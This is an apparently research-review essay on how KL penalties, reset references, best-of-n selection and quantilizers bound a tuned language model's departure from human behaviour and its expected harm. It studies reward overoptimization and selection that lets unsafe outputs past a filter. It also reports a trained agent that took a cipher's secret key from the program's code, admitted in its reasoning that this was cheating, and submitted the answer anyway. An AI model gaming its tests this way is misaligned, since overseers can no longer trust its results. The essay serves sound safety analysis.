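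The bigger limitation for safety is that "optimal" in the theorem means having the highest reward under whatever score the developers train on, even if that score is a bad proxy for what they want. If the highest-scoring repairs special-case the tests, resets preserve the model's access to those repairs just as well as they would to correct ones.

### The limit that a fixed reference provides

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference limits the total departure even when training doesn't converge. Training begins at the reference, where the KL divergence is zero. If the penalized objective ends no lower than it started, the penalty can't have grown by more than the reward did, so

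KL from the reference ≤ (rise in average reward)/β

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the model can't end up more than 20 nats from the reference.

After a reset, the same argument limits only the distance from the latest snapshot. Suppose that rewards are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that β is 0.05. One ideal round raises the average reward by 0.05 and has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Four rounds with resets raise the reward by 0.20. The divergences of the separate rounds sum to 2 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original model is 8 nats. With a fixed reference and the same β, a rise of 0.20 would allow at most 4 nats. After ten rounds with resets, the divergence from the original model is 50 nats, while a fixed reference would allow at most 10 for the same rise in reward.

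As the rounds continue, β therefore stops limiting the total. For ideal tilts, the only remaining limit is ln(1/p*), where p* is the original probability of the highest-scoring outputs. Averaged over prompts, this limit is at most ln C, so a model with a coverage of 6 can't move more than 1.79 nats on average, however many times the developers reset the reference.

This partly reconciles the case for resets with the worry about them. If the starting model already gives top-scoring answers fairly often, as it may with a pass-or-fail test on moderately difficult problems, repeated resets can't move it far from where it started. With a learned reward model, the ceiling is usually too high to give much protection. The ceiling is also high for problems the model almost never solves, which are often the ones developers most want to make progress on.

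*Scaling Up RL* describes a fixed reference as penalizing beneficial divergence from the base model. But the penalty applies equally to harmful divergence, which is why it is useful as a safeguard. A developer who resets the reference is relying on the reward to separate beneficial from harmful divergence at distances from the base model where nobody may have checked the reward. The section "What the total departure does to a safety guarantee" examines a forum argument that staged references lose the safety properties of a quantilizer.

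### Recipes without a fixed reference in 2026

According to Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture for the RLHF Book, the first team to tune language models on human feedback set a target KL divergence from the reference model and adjusted β, the weight of the KL penalty, automatically. β rose when the policy drifted beyond the target and fell when it stayed within it. Later developers mostly switched to a small constant β. KL penalties are still common where a reward model is trained to predict human preferences, but Lambert reports that they are disappearing from training recipes for agents that use tools over many steps.

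*GLM-5* (2026) removes the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, in that order. According to the paper, training on different goals in sequence can gradually erode earlier skills. To recover those skills, the model learns in a final stage from checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages.

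This last stage uses KL divergence again, in another form. The model writes an answer, and the training signal is the log ratio of the checkpoint's probability for that answer to the model's own. Training on this signal amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the model to the checkpoint. But earlier optimization produced the checkpoints, so staying close to them preserves skills without limiting the distance from human behavior.

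Lambert also says that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the practice extends to very large systems. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also describe the earlier Kimi K1.5 and K2 methods without a fixed reference, but they say the log ratio of the new policy to the latest one is trained to match how far an answer's reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average. This ties each update to the latest policy without a separate penalty, much like resetting the reference every time.

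*Tmax* (2026), by Ivison, Yin, Lambert and colleagues, gives a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal and sets β to zero. According to Lambert, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team dropped it. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, but higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, more samples per problem and more reliable test environments helped. The recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark from 20.5% to 29.6%.

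These recipes still limit how far the model moves in training, but over much shorter distances. Large training systems generate text with one copy of the model while updating another, and the two can drift apart. The GLM-5 team discards any token whose probability under the training copy is more than twice, or less than half, its probability under the generating copy. TMax similarly ignores tokens on which the two copies have diverged too far. Lambert thinks this drift, more than drift from the initial model, is now the main cause of failure in long agent tasks.

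Such limits control how fast the policy moves but don't fix the total distance. Suppose each of 500 updates has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats from the policy before it. In the Gaussian case, the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.5 nats if the updates are unrelated, and 250 nats if they all push in the same direction.

The quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw is closer to the second case. But they found that PPO, the algorithm they used, already keeps the policy close to its recent versions, which slowed the growth and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. They could not explain why. Lambert also shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. So removing the penalty doesn't always make the policy keep drifting from the reference, but nothing in the recipe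 prevents it.

Lambert's main justification is that verifiable rewards, such as passing a test, are much harder to overoptimize than learned reward models. An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues on grade-school mathematics supports this, since a KL penalty was needed only when the reward was unreliable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% before training. With a rule-based reward, it reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers instead, its score rose to 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it.

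Tests are not always reliable, though. The TMax team had its 14,601 automatically generated tasks reviewed by GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged that 76% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Training on the repaired tasks gave a score of 65.6% on a smaller benchmark, compared with 59.8% for training on the originals. Even after the repairs, a light check of the trained model found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the program's own code, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway. The benchmark's tests caught both attempts and scored them zero. It is unclear whether a penalty for moving away from the original model would have prevented them.

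Some developers still use a penalty, mainly to keep training productive. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports training a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. With no penalty (β = 0), the entropy of the model's outputs fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. With β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, accuracy kept rising well past that point. The NVIDIA team also argues for a small penalty when the starting model can already reason well. In both recipes the penalty preserves variety early on but does not cap how far the finished model can move from the first one.

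Developers can train without a KL penalty and still measure the KL divergence from the starting model. The OLMo run logged that divergence throughout, although it had no penalty.

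## Best-of-n on a model that has already been optimized

A log of KL divergence from the starting model throughout training does not include selection done after training. If the software company then submits the best of 16 repairs for each bug, its customers see a different distribution from the tuned model's. This selection can move the output much further from human behavior than you would expect from its KL divergence alone.

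### A tilt followed by best-of-16

Suppose the reward r has a standard normal distribution over human repairs (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and tuning starts directly from P0. With β = 0.5, the ideal tilt multiplies each repair's probability by exp(2r) and renormalizes, which moves the mean reward to 2 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. The tuned model's log density ratio to P0 is 2r − 2. This averages 2 over the model's own outputs, so the engineers report 2.00 nats.

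The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the best of 16 repairs from the tuned model has an average reward of 3.766. The selection step's own KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.835 nats. The two stages sum to 3.84 nats, but the total needs the tuning stage's log ratio averaged over the winners:

1.835 + (2 × 3.766 − 2) = 7.37 nats

Tuning made a typical output of the tuned model about 7 times as likely as it was among human repairs. Selection returns repairs with a reward of 3.766, which tuning made about 250 times as likely. Only about one human repair in 12,000 scores that high, whereas one in 44 reaches the average that tuning alone would produce, and one in 26 reaches the average that best-of-16 alone would produce.

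The total depends on how closely the selection score matches the tuning reward:

| Selection score | Sum of the stages (nats) | Average tuning reward of the winners | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the tuning reward | 3.84 | 3.77 | 7.37 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with it | 3.84 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Unrelated to it | 3.84 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Exact reverse of it | 3.84 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

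If the two scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the excess over the sum is

ρ · √(2K) · m

where K is the tuning stage's KL divergence and m is the average of the best of n standard normal draws. The factor m grows slowly, from 1.77 at n = 16 to 2.34 at n = 64. The other factor can be large. On a model tuned to 50 nats, best-of-16 with the same reward still reports 1.84 nats, but it adds 19.5 nats to the total.

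Best-of-n compounds much less when the earlier optimization was also best-of-n, and the excess is always below 1 nat. Best-of-19 has almost the same KL divergence as the tilt in the example, 2.00 nats, but applying best-of-16 on top brings the total to only 4.72 nats. The total is lower because best-of-19 makes no output more than 19 times as likely, while the Gaussian tilt has no such limit.

A pass-or-fail reward does cap the total KL divergence. In the earlier example of a difficult bug, 5% of human repairs pass the tests. One round of tuning raises the pass rate to 28%, with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats. Running the same tests on 16 samples from the tuned model and submitting one that passes raises the rate to 99.5%, with a further divergence of 1.24 nats. The two stages sum to 1.52 nats, but the final output's divergence from the original human repairs is 2.95 nats, just below the ceiling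 of 3.00.

### An early test of the combination

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared the two stages separately and together. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations of searching the web to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers, and used it both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several samples.

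At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation model's single answers 58% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model instead of the imitation model gave little further benefit, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main systems.

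Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons: both methods optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and reinforcement learning lowers the entropy of the model's answers, so 64 samples cover fewer possibilities. The reward model may also have been especially unreliable for the combination, because most of its training comparisons came from imitation and best-of-n models rather than from models trained by reinforcement learning.

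If the reward model explains the small gain in quality, selection may have moved the answers much further from the demonstrations without making them better. If low entropy explains it, selection had little to choose from and moved the answers only slightly. Human preferences alone can't distinguish these cases, so a small gain isn't evidence that behavior changed only slightly.

### When the samples repeat one another

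There is good evidence that tuning makes a model's samples more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and logical content. Models trained with human feedback produced substantially less varied outputs for a given input than models given only supervised fine-tuning.

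The standard formula for best-of-n then overstates the last stage. Suppose the tuned model gives its highest-scoring answer with probability ε and spreads the rest over many answers that are each very rare. At least one of n samples is the top answer with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ, so dividing this by ε gives the top answer's density ratio. Otherwise the winner has some rank u below 1 − ε, where the density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹ as before. Averaging the logarithms over both cases gives

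(1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is an upper bound even when other answers are common too. For best-of-16 it gives:

| Probability of the top answer before selection | Bound on the KL of best-of-16 (nats) |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.84 |
| 5% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 1.49 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Engineers usually don't know which of all possible answers would score highest. Beirami and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the KL divergence from the model's probability for the winning answer, and averaging the estimate over many selections. They conjecture that this average never falls below the true KL divergence, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical examples.

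The correction applies only to exact repeats. Two repairs that differ only in a variable name are different texts, so the KL divergence over texts can stay close to 1.84 nats even if all 16 samples fix the bug in the same way. In that case, the KL divergence over kinds of repair would be much smaller.

The total KL divergence can be large even when the figure for the last stage is small. If 1% of people would write a certain repair and the tuned model writes it 90% of the time, tuning has a KL divergence of 3.82 nats. When that repair also scores highest, best-of-16 almost always returns it, and its KL divergence from the tuned model is only 0.11 nats. The true total is 4.61 nats. Adding the two stages gives 3.93 nats with the corrected figure for best-of-16, which is too low, and 5.66 with the standard formula, which is too high.

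### Training a model for the selection it will undergo

Some researchers have responded to the loss of variety by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) first measured the problem on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model already tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward, raised the share of CodeContests problems that the model solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%.

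Their alternative maximizes max@k, the expected score of the best of k samples. The training algorithm draws n samples for a problem and finds the highest score in every possible group of k. It credits each sample with the highest scores of all the groups that contain it. For example, suppose three repairs pass 0%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k = 2. The highest scores in the three pairs are 0.5, 1 and 1. Each repair's credit is the sum of the highest scores from its two pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67.

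The mediocre repair gets no more credit than the useless one, because a best-of-2 system that already has the perfect repair gains nothing from either. Ordinary training would favor the mediocre repair over the useless one, which is how the adequate repair in the previous section became more likely while the excellent one became less likely.

Bagirov and colleagues also adjusted the method for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the model, which is common in large training runs. Average scores rose on all five coding benchmarks:

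| Benchmark | One sample, before | One sample, after | Best of 128, before | Best of 128, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.317 | 0.370 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.266 | 0.338 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
| LiveBench | 0.158 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.226 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.619 | 0.710 |

Most of the gains in the best-of-128 score are modest. But several earlier methods with the same aim lowered that score on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, so even leaving it unchanged would have improved on them.

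The experiments report scores but not the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the original model, so the effect on total divergence has to be worked out from theory. On hard problems, this kind of training should increase it. Suppose 1% of human repairs for a hard bug pass the tests. Without tuning, best-of-16 would return a passing repair 15% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.27 nats. If training first raises the pass rate of a single sample to 5%, best-of-16 succeeds 56% of the time. The trained model's KL divergence from the original is only 0.04 nats, and selection adds a divergence of 1.01 nats from the trained model, but the selected outputs diverge from the original model by 1.90 nats, which is more than the sum of the two.

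Any method of raising the success rate from 1% to 56% requires at least 1.90 nats. Max@k training can still lower the total compared with ordinary reinforcement learning if it avoids changes that don't help the best sample, such as settling on one style. On easy problems, there is little to gain from changing the model at all. But a method that makes selection succeed more often on problems people rarely solve must move the output further from what people do.

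### Reward hacking at inference

These effects matter more because the score is sometimes wrong. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They call the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall the hacking threshold.

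The researchers' main experiment sampled from a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had learned only from demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning or other preference training, so selection was the first stage to use a reward. The researchers trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew, as in the scaling curves of Gao and colleagues. In others, the proxy was so poor that any selection did harm.

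Their remedy, HedgeTune, needs a one-time sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores into ranks and solves for the n at which more samples stop helping. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the proxy score and T is the temperature. Lowering T brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-n, while raising it brings the choice closer to uniformly random. In a simulation where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

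The average true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it can't, whatever the true reward is. For example, if the true reward at proxy rank u is u − 0.8u³⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰⁰, best-of-5 averages 0.72, best-of-100 averages 0.45 and best-of-10,000 averages 0.93. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but a designer who relies on it should check more than one range of n.

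A threshold measured on an untuned model will also be too high after tuning on the same proxy. Suppose the untuned model's true quality peaks at best-of-64. If the company trains the model to behave like best-of-16, the peak moves to best-of-4. After the 2-nat tilt in the Gaussian example, even best-of-two may go past the peak. Best-of-64 on the untuned model has an average reward of 2.34, while the tuned model averages 2 with a single sample and 2.56 with the best of two. So the company has to calibrate the threshold on samples from the model it will deploy.

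### What softer selection can guarantee

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze soft best-of-n in more detail. For rewards between 0 and R, they show that its KL divergence from the sampled model is at most

ln [N / (1 + (N−1) · exp(−R/T))]

The proof bounds the log density ratio of every output, so the bound also applies to the maximum log ratio. With R = 1, T = 0.5 and N = 16, no output becomes more than 5.3 times as likely, compared with 16 times for ordinary best-of-16. A designer who also knows a cap on how much tuning can raise any output's probability can multiply the two caps to bound the combined increase.

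They also bound the regret, meaning how far the average true reward falls short of the best possible:

regret ≤ √ε · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R · √(½ ln(1 + (C_proxy−1)/N)) + T · ln C_true

Here C_true is one divided by the sampled model's probability of giving a truly best answer, and C_proxy is the same for the answers that the proxy scores highest. The first term comes from errors in the proxy, the second from drawing too few samples, and the third from not always choosing the sample with the highest proxy score. Lowering T shrinks the third term. But ε is an average squared error that gives more weight to large errors as T falls, and for ordinary best-of-n it becomes the largest squared error on any answer. When the proxy is poor, some intermediate temperature can therefore have a better guarantee than ordinary best-of-n, though a better upper bound doesn't prove better performance.

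If earlier tuning on the proxy has reduced the probability of the truly best repair from 10% to 1%, C_true rises from 10 to 100. The same tuning makes the repairs with the highest proxy scores more common, so C_proxy falls and fewer samples are enough to find them, but this doesn't help if they are the wrong repairs.

Aminian and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and had GPT-4o rate how harmless the responses were. With a strong reward model, there was little reason to soften the selection. With a weaker one, performance fell at large N, and soft selection made the drop smaller. They identify the sampled model only as Olmo-2 1B, so it is unclear whether it had already had preference training. They did not tune it on either reward model themselves.

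Soft selection can still compound with earlier tuning, because with many samples it approaches an exponential tilt with β = T. In the Gaussian example, soft selection at T = 1 has a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats from the tuned model, but it raises the total divergence from 2 nats to 4.5.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Another approach still picks the response with the highest score but changes how the score is calculated. Reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike their training data, so Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of text and poor for unusual ones. The researchers subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each response's reward before choosing the winner.

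They sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and selected mainly with an open reward model called OASST. They did no further tuning against OASST. Accuracy at the best N and at N = 512 was:

| Selection rule | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Competition math (MATH-500) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
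| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, and it helped on the other two benchmarks even though its network was trained only on GSM8K. But on those two, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward worked best, so the penalty's success there is evidence of a bad reward model as much as of a good penalty.

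The "typical" responses in this method come from the model being sampled. If earlier tuning gave that model a strange habit, the network will learn to treat the habit as typical, and the penalty won't discourage it. Yu and colleagues' method therefore limits how far responses move from the previous stage, much as a KL penalty with a reset reference does. A company worried about the total change across stages could train the network on human repairs instead, but the penalty would then also apply to harmless differences between the model's style and people's.

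### Selection behind a safety filter

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how ranking can undermine a filter that discards unsafe samples beforehand. A few unsafe responses will get through, and if the reward model scores some of them above every safe response, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return one of them. If 1% of samples both pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe response with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

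To test this, the researchers drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, and the researchers did not tune it further on either reward model they used to rank responses. The filter was Llama Guard 3, and a separate classifier determined which responses counted as unsafe.

With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256, but with the Skywork reward model it fell to 6.8%. The samples and the filter's decisions were identical, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. With either reward model, 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe share came from cases where only unsafe responses had passed the filter. The rest came from cases where an unsafe response outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with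 Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a selection rule that limits how far the final distribution can move from the filtered one. Its rate of unsafe responses stayed closer than best-of-n's to the rate from choosing randomly among the passing responses. This helped with the Beaver reward model but not with Skywork, where the limited rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time and plain best-of-n 6.8%. When the reward model scores safe responses higher, limiting selection loses some of the safety benefit.

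They prove a general limit for rules of this kind. If a share κ of the passing responses is unsafe, and C is the average density ratio of the final distribution to the filtered one, then the chance of returning an unsafe response is at most

κ + √((C−1) · κ · (1−κ))

For κ = 1% and C = 4, the limit is 18%. Here κ is the share for the model that the system samples from, after all its earlier training. If the company's tuning had already raised κ to 5% by rewarding the same unsafe responses that the ranking favors, the limit would be 43% with the same filter and selection rule.

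## What the total departure does to a safety guarantee

Wachi and colleagues' limit uses an average density ratio and covers a single selection step. A cap on the largest ratio gives a simpler guarantee that extends to a whole pipeline. Let h(x) be the harm done by output x, which is never negative. If no output is more than M times as likely under the final distribution P as under P0, then

Σ P(x)·h(x) ≤ Σ M·P0(x)·h(x) = M · Σ P0(x)·h(x)

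The system's expected harm is therefore at most M times the expected harm from human behavior. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which outputs are harmful. For a q-quantilizer, M is 1/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of its starting distribution and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, as in MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper.

Since caps multiply along a chain, so do these limits:

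expected harm ≤ M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · (expected harm under human behavior)

For the software company's pipeline with best-of-16, the product is 640, so if hidden damage from human repairs averages 5 cents per repair, the assistant's averages at most $32. Setting h to 1 for one kind of output and 0 for everything else gives a limit on that output's probability. A kind of repair that people write once in a million times can make up at most 0.064% of the assistant's submissions. Over 1,000 independent repairs, the chance of at least one such submission could be as high as 47%, compared with 0.1% for people.

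Without more information about the harm, no smaller multiplier is safe, because all of the harm might come from the output with the largest density ratio, and expected harm would then grow by exactly that ratio. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls a related theorem of Taylor's the important part of the work. The theorem is that if a designer knows only that the starting policy has limited expected harm, no method gets more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case harm.

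By that standard the company's pipeline is inefficient. If all three stages use the same score, its submissions rank on average in the top 0.15% of human repairs. A single quantilizer with q = 1/340 would have the same average rank and a cap of 340 instead of 640. Best-of-16 gives its full boost only to the very best repair, but the guarantee has to cover the case where that repair is the harmful one.

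### What a KL figure guarantees

Suppose the company knows only that its total KL divergence from human programmers is K. Some event has probability ε among people and p in the final system. Since merging outputs into groups can't raise a KL divergence,

K ≥ p ln(p/ε) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−ε)]

The sum p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) is never below −ln 2, and the term −(1−p) ln(1−ε) is never negative. So K is at least p ln(1/ε) − ln 2, which rearranges to

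p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε)

The pipeline's total is 5.52 nats. For a one-in-a-million event, the limit is 6.21/13.82, or about 45%.

| How often people do it | Limit from the cap of 640 | Limit from 5.52 nats alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4% | 68% |
| 1 in a million | 0.064% | 45% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000064% | 30% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer divides the cap's limit on its probability by a thousand but has little effect on the KL figure's limit. The difference matters most for rare disasters. If an event does $1 million of damage and people cause it once in a million repairs, their average damage is $1 per repair. The cap limits the assistant's average to $640, while the KL figure allows $450,000. If the event is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times worse, the human average is still $1 and the cap's limit is still $640, but the KL figure now allows about $300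 million.

Both limits are correct, but the 45% is the worst case among all systems 5.52 nats from human behavior. A system could reach it only by making one rare event about 450,000 times as likely. The company's three operations can't do that, because together they never make anything more than 640 times as likely. They reach 5.52 nats by spreading a moderate boost over many good repairs. But someone who sees only the KL figure can't tell which kind of system produced it. To guarantee 0.064% from KL divergence alone, the company would have to keep the total below 0.0035 nats.

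### Caps applied at every step

The company's caps apply to complete repairs. An agent that quantilizes each step of a long task separately has a much weaker guarantee. The probability of a sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of each step given the ones before it. Quantilizing can multiply each of these by up to 1/q, so a sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. At q = 0.1, six steps can make a one-in-a-million sequence a million times as likely, so the guarantee no longer limits its probability.

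Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a person would make a certain risky edit 10% of the time at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, and the agent's score ranks this edit highest. A 10% quantilizer then makes the edit at every step. If each edit does $1 of damage, expected damage rises from $1 to $10, the same tenfold increase as for a single step. But if damage occurs only when all ten edits are present, its probability rises from one in ten billion to certainty.

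Comments on *Explained simply quantilizers* give the same warning about correlated episodes, such as successive days of stock trading. MIRI's summary also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One response is to assume that the second kind of harm does not occur. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies step-by-step decision problems in which the unknown cost is a penalty term in the reward, which amounts to assuming that costs at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

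The agent can instead quantilize over complete plans, so the factor 1/q applies only once. This requires a good model of how people carry out whole tasks, including the rare ways they do so.

### When human behavior is a fit starting point

Limiting the assistant's rate of harm to a multiple of the human rate is reassuring only if the human rate is low. With a cap of 640, the guarantee sets no limit on anything people do more than once in 640 times. For example, if programmers leave a security hole in 1% of their repairs, the guarantee allows a hole in every repair the assistant submits.

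Carey makes this condition precise by splitting the true reward into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden part averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, but must then respect it when demonstrating the task.

Carey's guarantee also needs a ceiling b on the hidden part, meaning that no action can be better than its score by more than b. For a system with a density cap of M, the argument gives

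average true reward ≥ (average score) − M·k − (M−1)·b

The harm h, defined as b minus the hidden reward, is never negative. It averages at most b + k over the demonstrations, and so at most M(b + k) over the system's outputs. The average hidden loss is therefore at most M(b + k) − b. With M = 640, k = 0.01 and no hidden benefits (b = 0), this limit is 6.4. Allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 raises it to 645.4, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset serious hidden harms, leaving an acceptable average, and optimization might then boost only the harms.

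Carey proves that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. It isn't obvious which case describes software repair. A human programmer may do useful things that no test measures, such as simplifying code for the next person, so b is probably above zero.

Carey's three games give mixed evidence on how well the theory predicts results. Quantilizers beat the pure optimizers in all three, although the theory didn't guarantee it. The guarantee against hidden losses applied only to a pinball game, where the designer wanted high scores without the trick of trapping the ball. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in that game. They did best in the hopping-robot game, where the guarantee didn't apply, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat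 imitation. Trained networks only approximate true quantilizers, so they may not meet the guarantee even where it applies.

### Rare and enormous errors

For KL divergence, the size of the reward errors matters as well as their frequency. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model without actually being any better.

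The construction slightly raises the probability of enormous errors. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a billion from 10⁻²⁷ to one in 100 million also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence below 0.000001 nats. The other outputs keep almost the same probabilities, so true quality hardly changes.

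In this construction, the policy is mostly a copy of the starting model, so "catastrophic" means that it fails to gain anything. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the damage from software faults is heavy-tailed, expected damage could increase enormously even when the KL divergence is tiny and the reward is reliable.

A density cap rules this out. In the example, errors average 1.5 under the starting distribution, and no distribution within a cap of 640 can average more than 12.9. A hard cut on the score stays within its harm limit but may still fail to improve quality. Kwa and colleagues show that when large errors are independent of true quality and much more common than large differences in quality, keeping only outputs with very high scores yields outputs of average quality.

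How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

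Light-tailed errors aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they think real errors are probably not independent. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high scores then returns mediocre outputs. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

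Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards as one way to prevent the heavy-tailed failure, and a pass-or-fail test suite already gives a bounded reward. They also warn that a bounded reward can hide real differences, because a trading agent whose rewards are clipped has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one.

A later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes the divergence instead of the reward. It limits a Rényi divergence of order above 1 and proves that the reward then stays finite for heavy tails that fall like exp(−tᶿ), with θ below 1. The example above suggests why. Making errors above a million 10¹³ times as likely gives a Rényi divergence of 18.4 nats at order 2, but a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the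 reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

Every guarantee so far measures departure from P0, but a developer can only penalize departure from a model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a model trained to imitate people does not necessarily keep behavior human-like.

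Part of the problem is that imitation training barely penalizes a model for doing things no human would do. A tuned policy can keep those behaviors, however far they are from human behavior, without adding to its KL divergence from the imitation-trained model.

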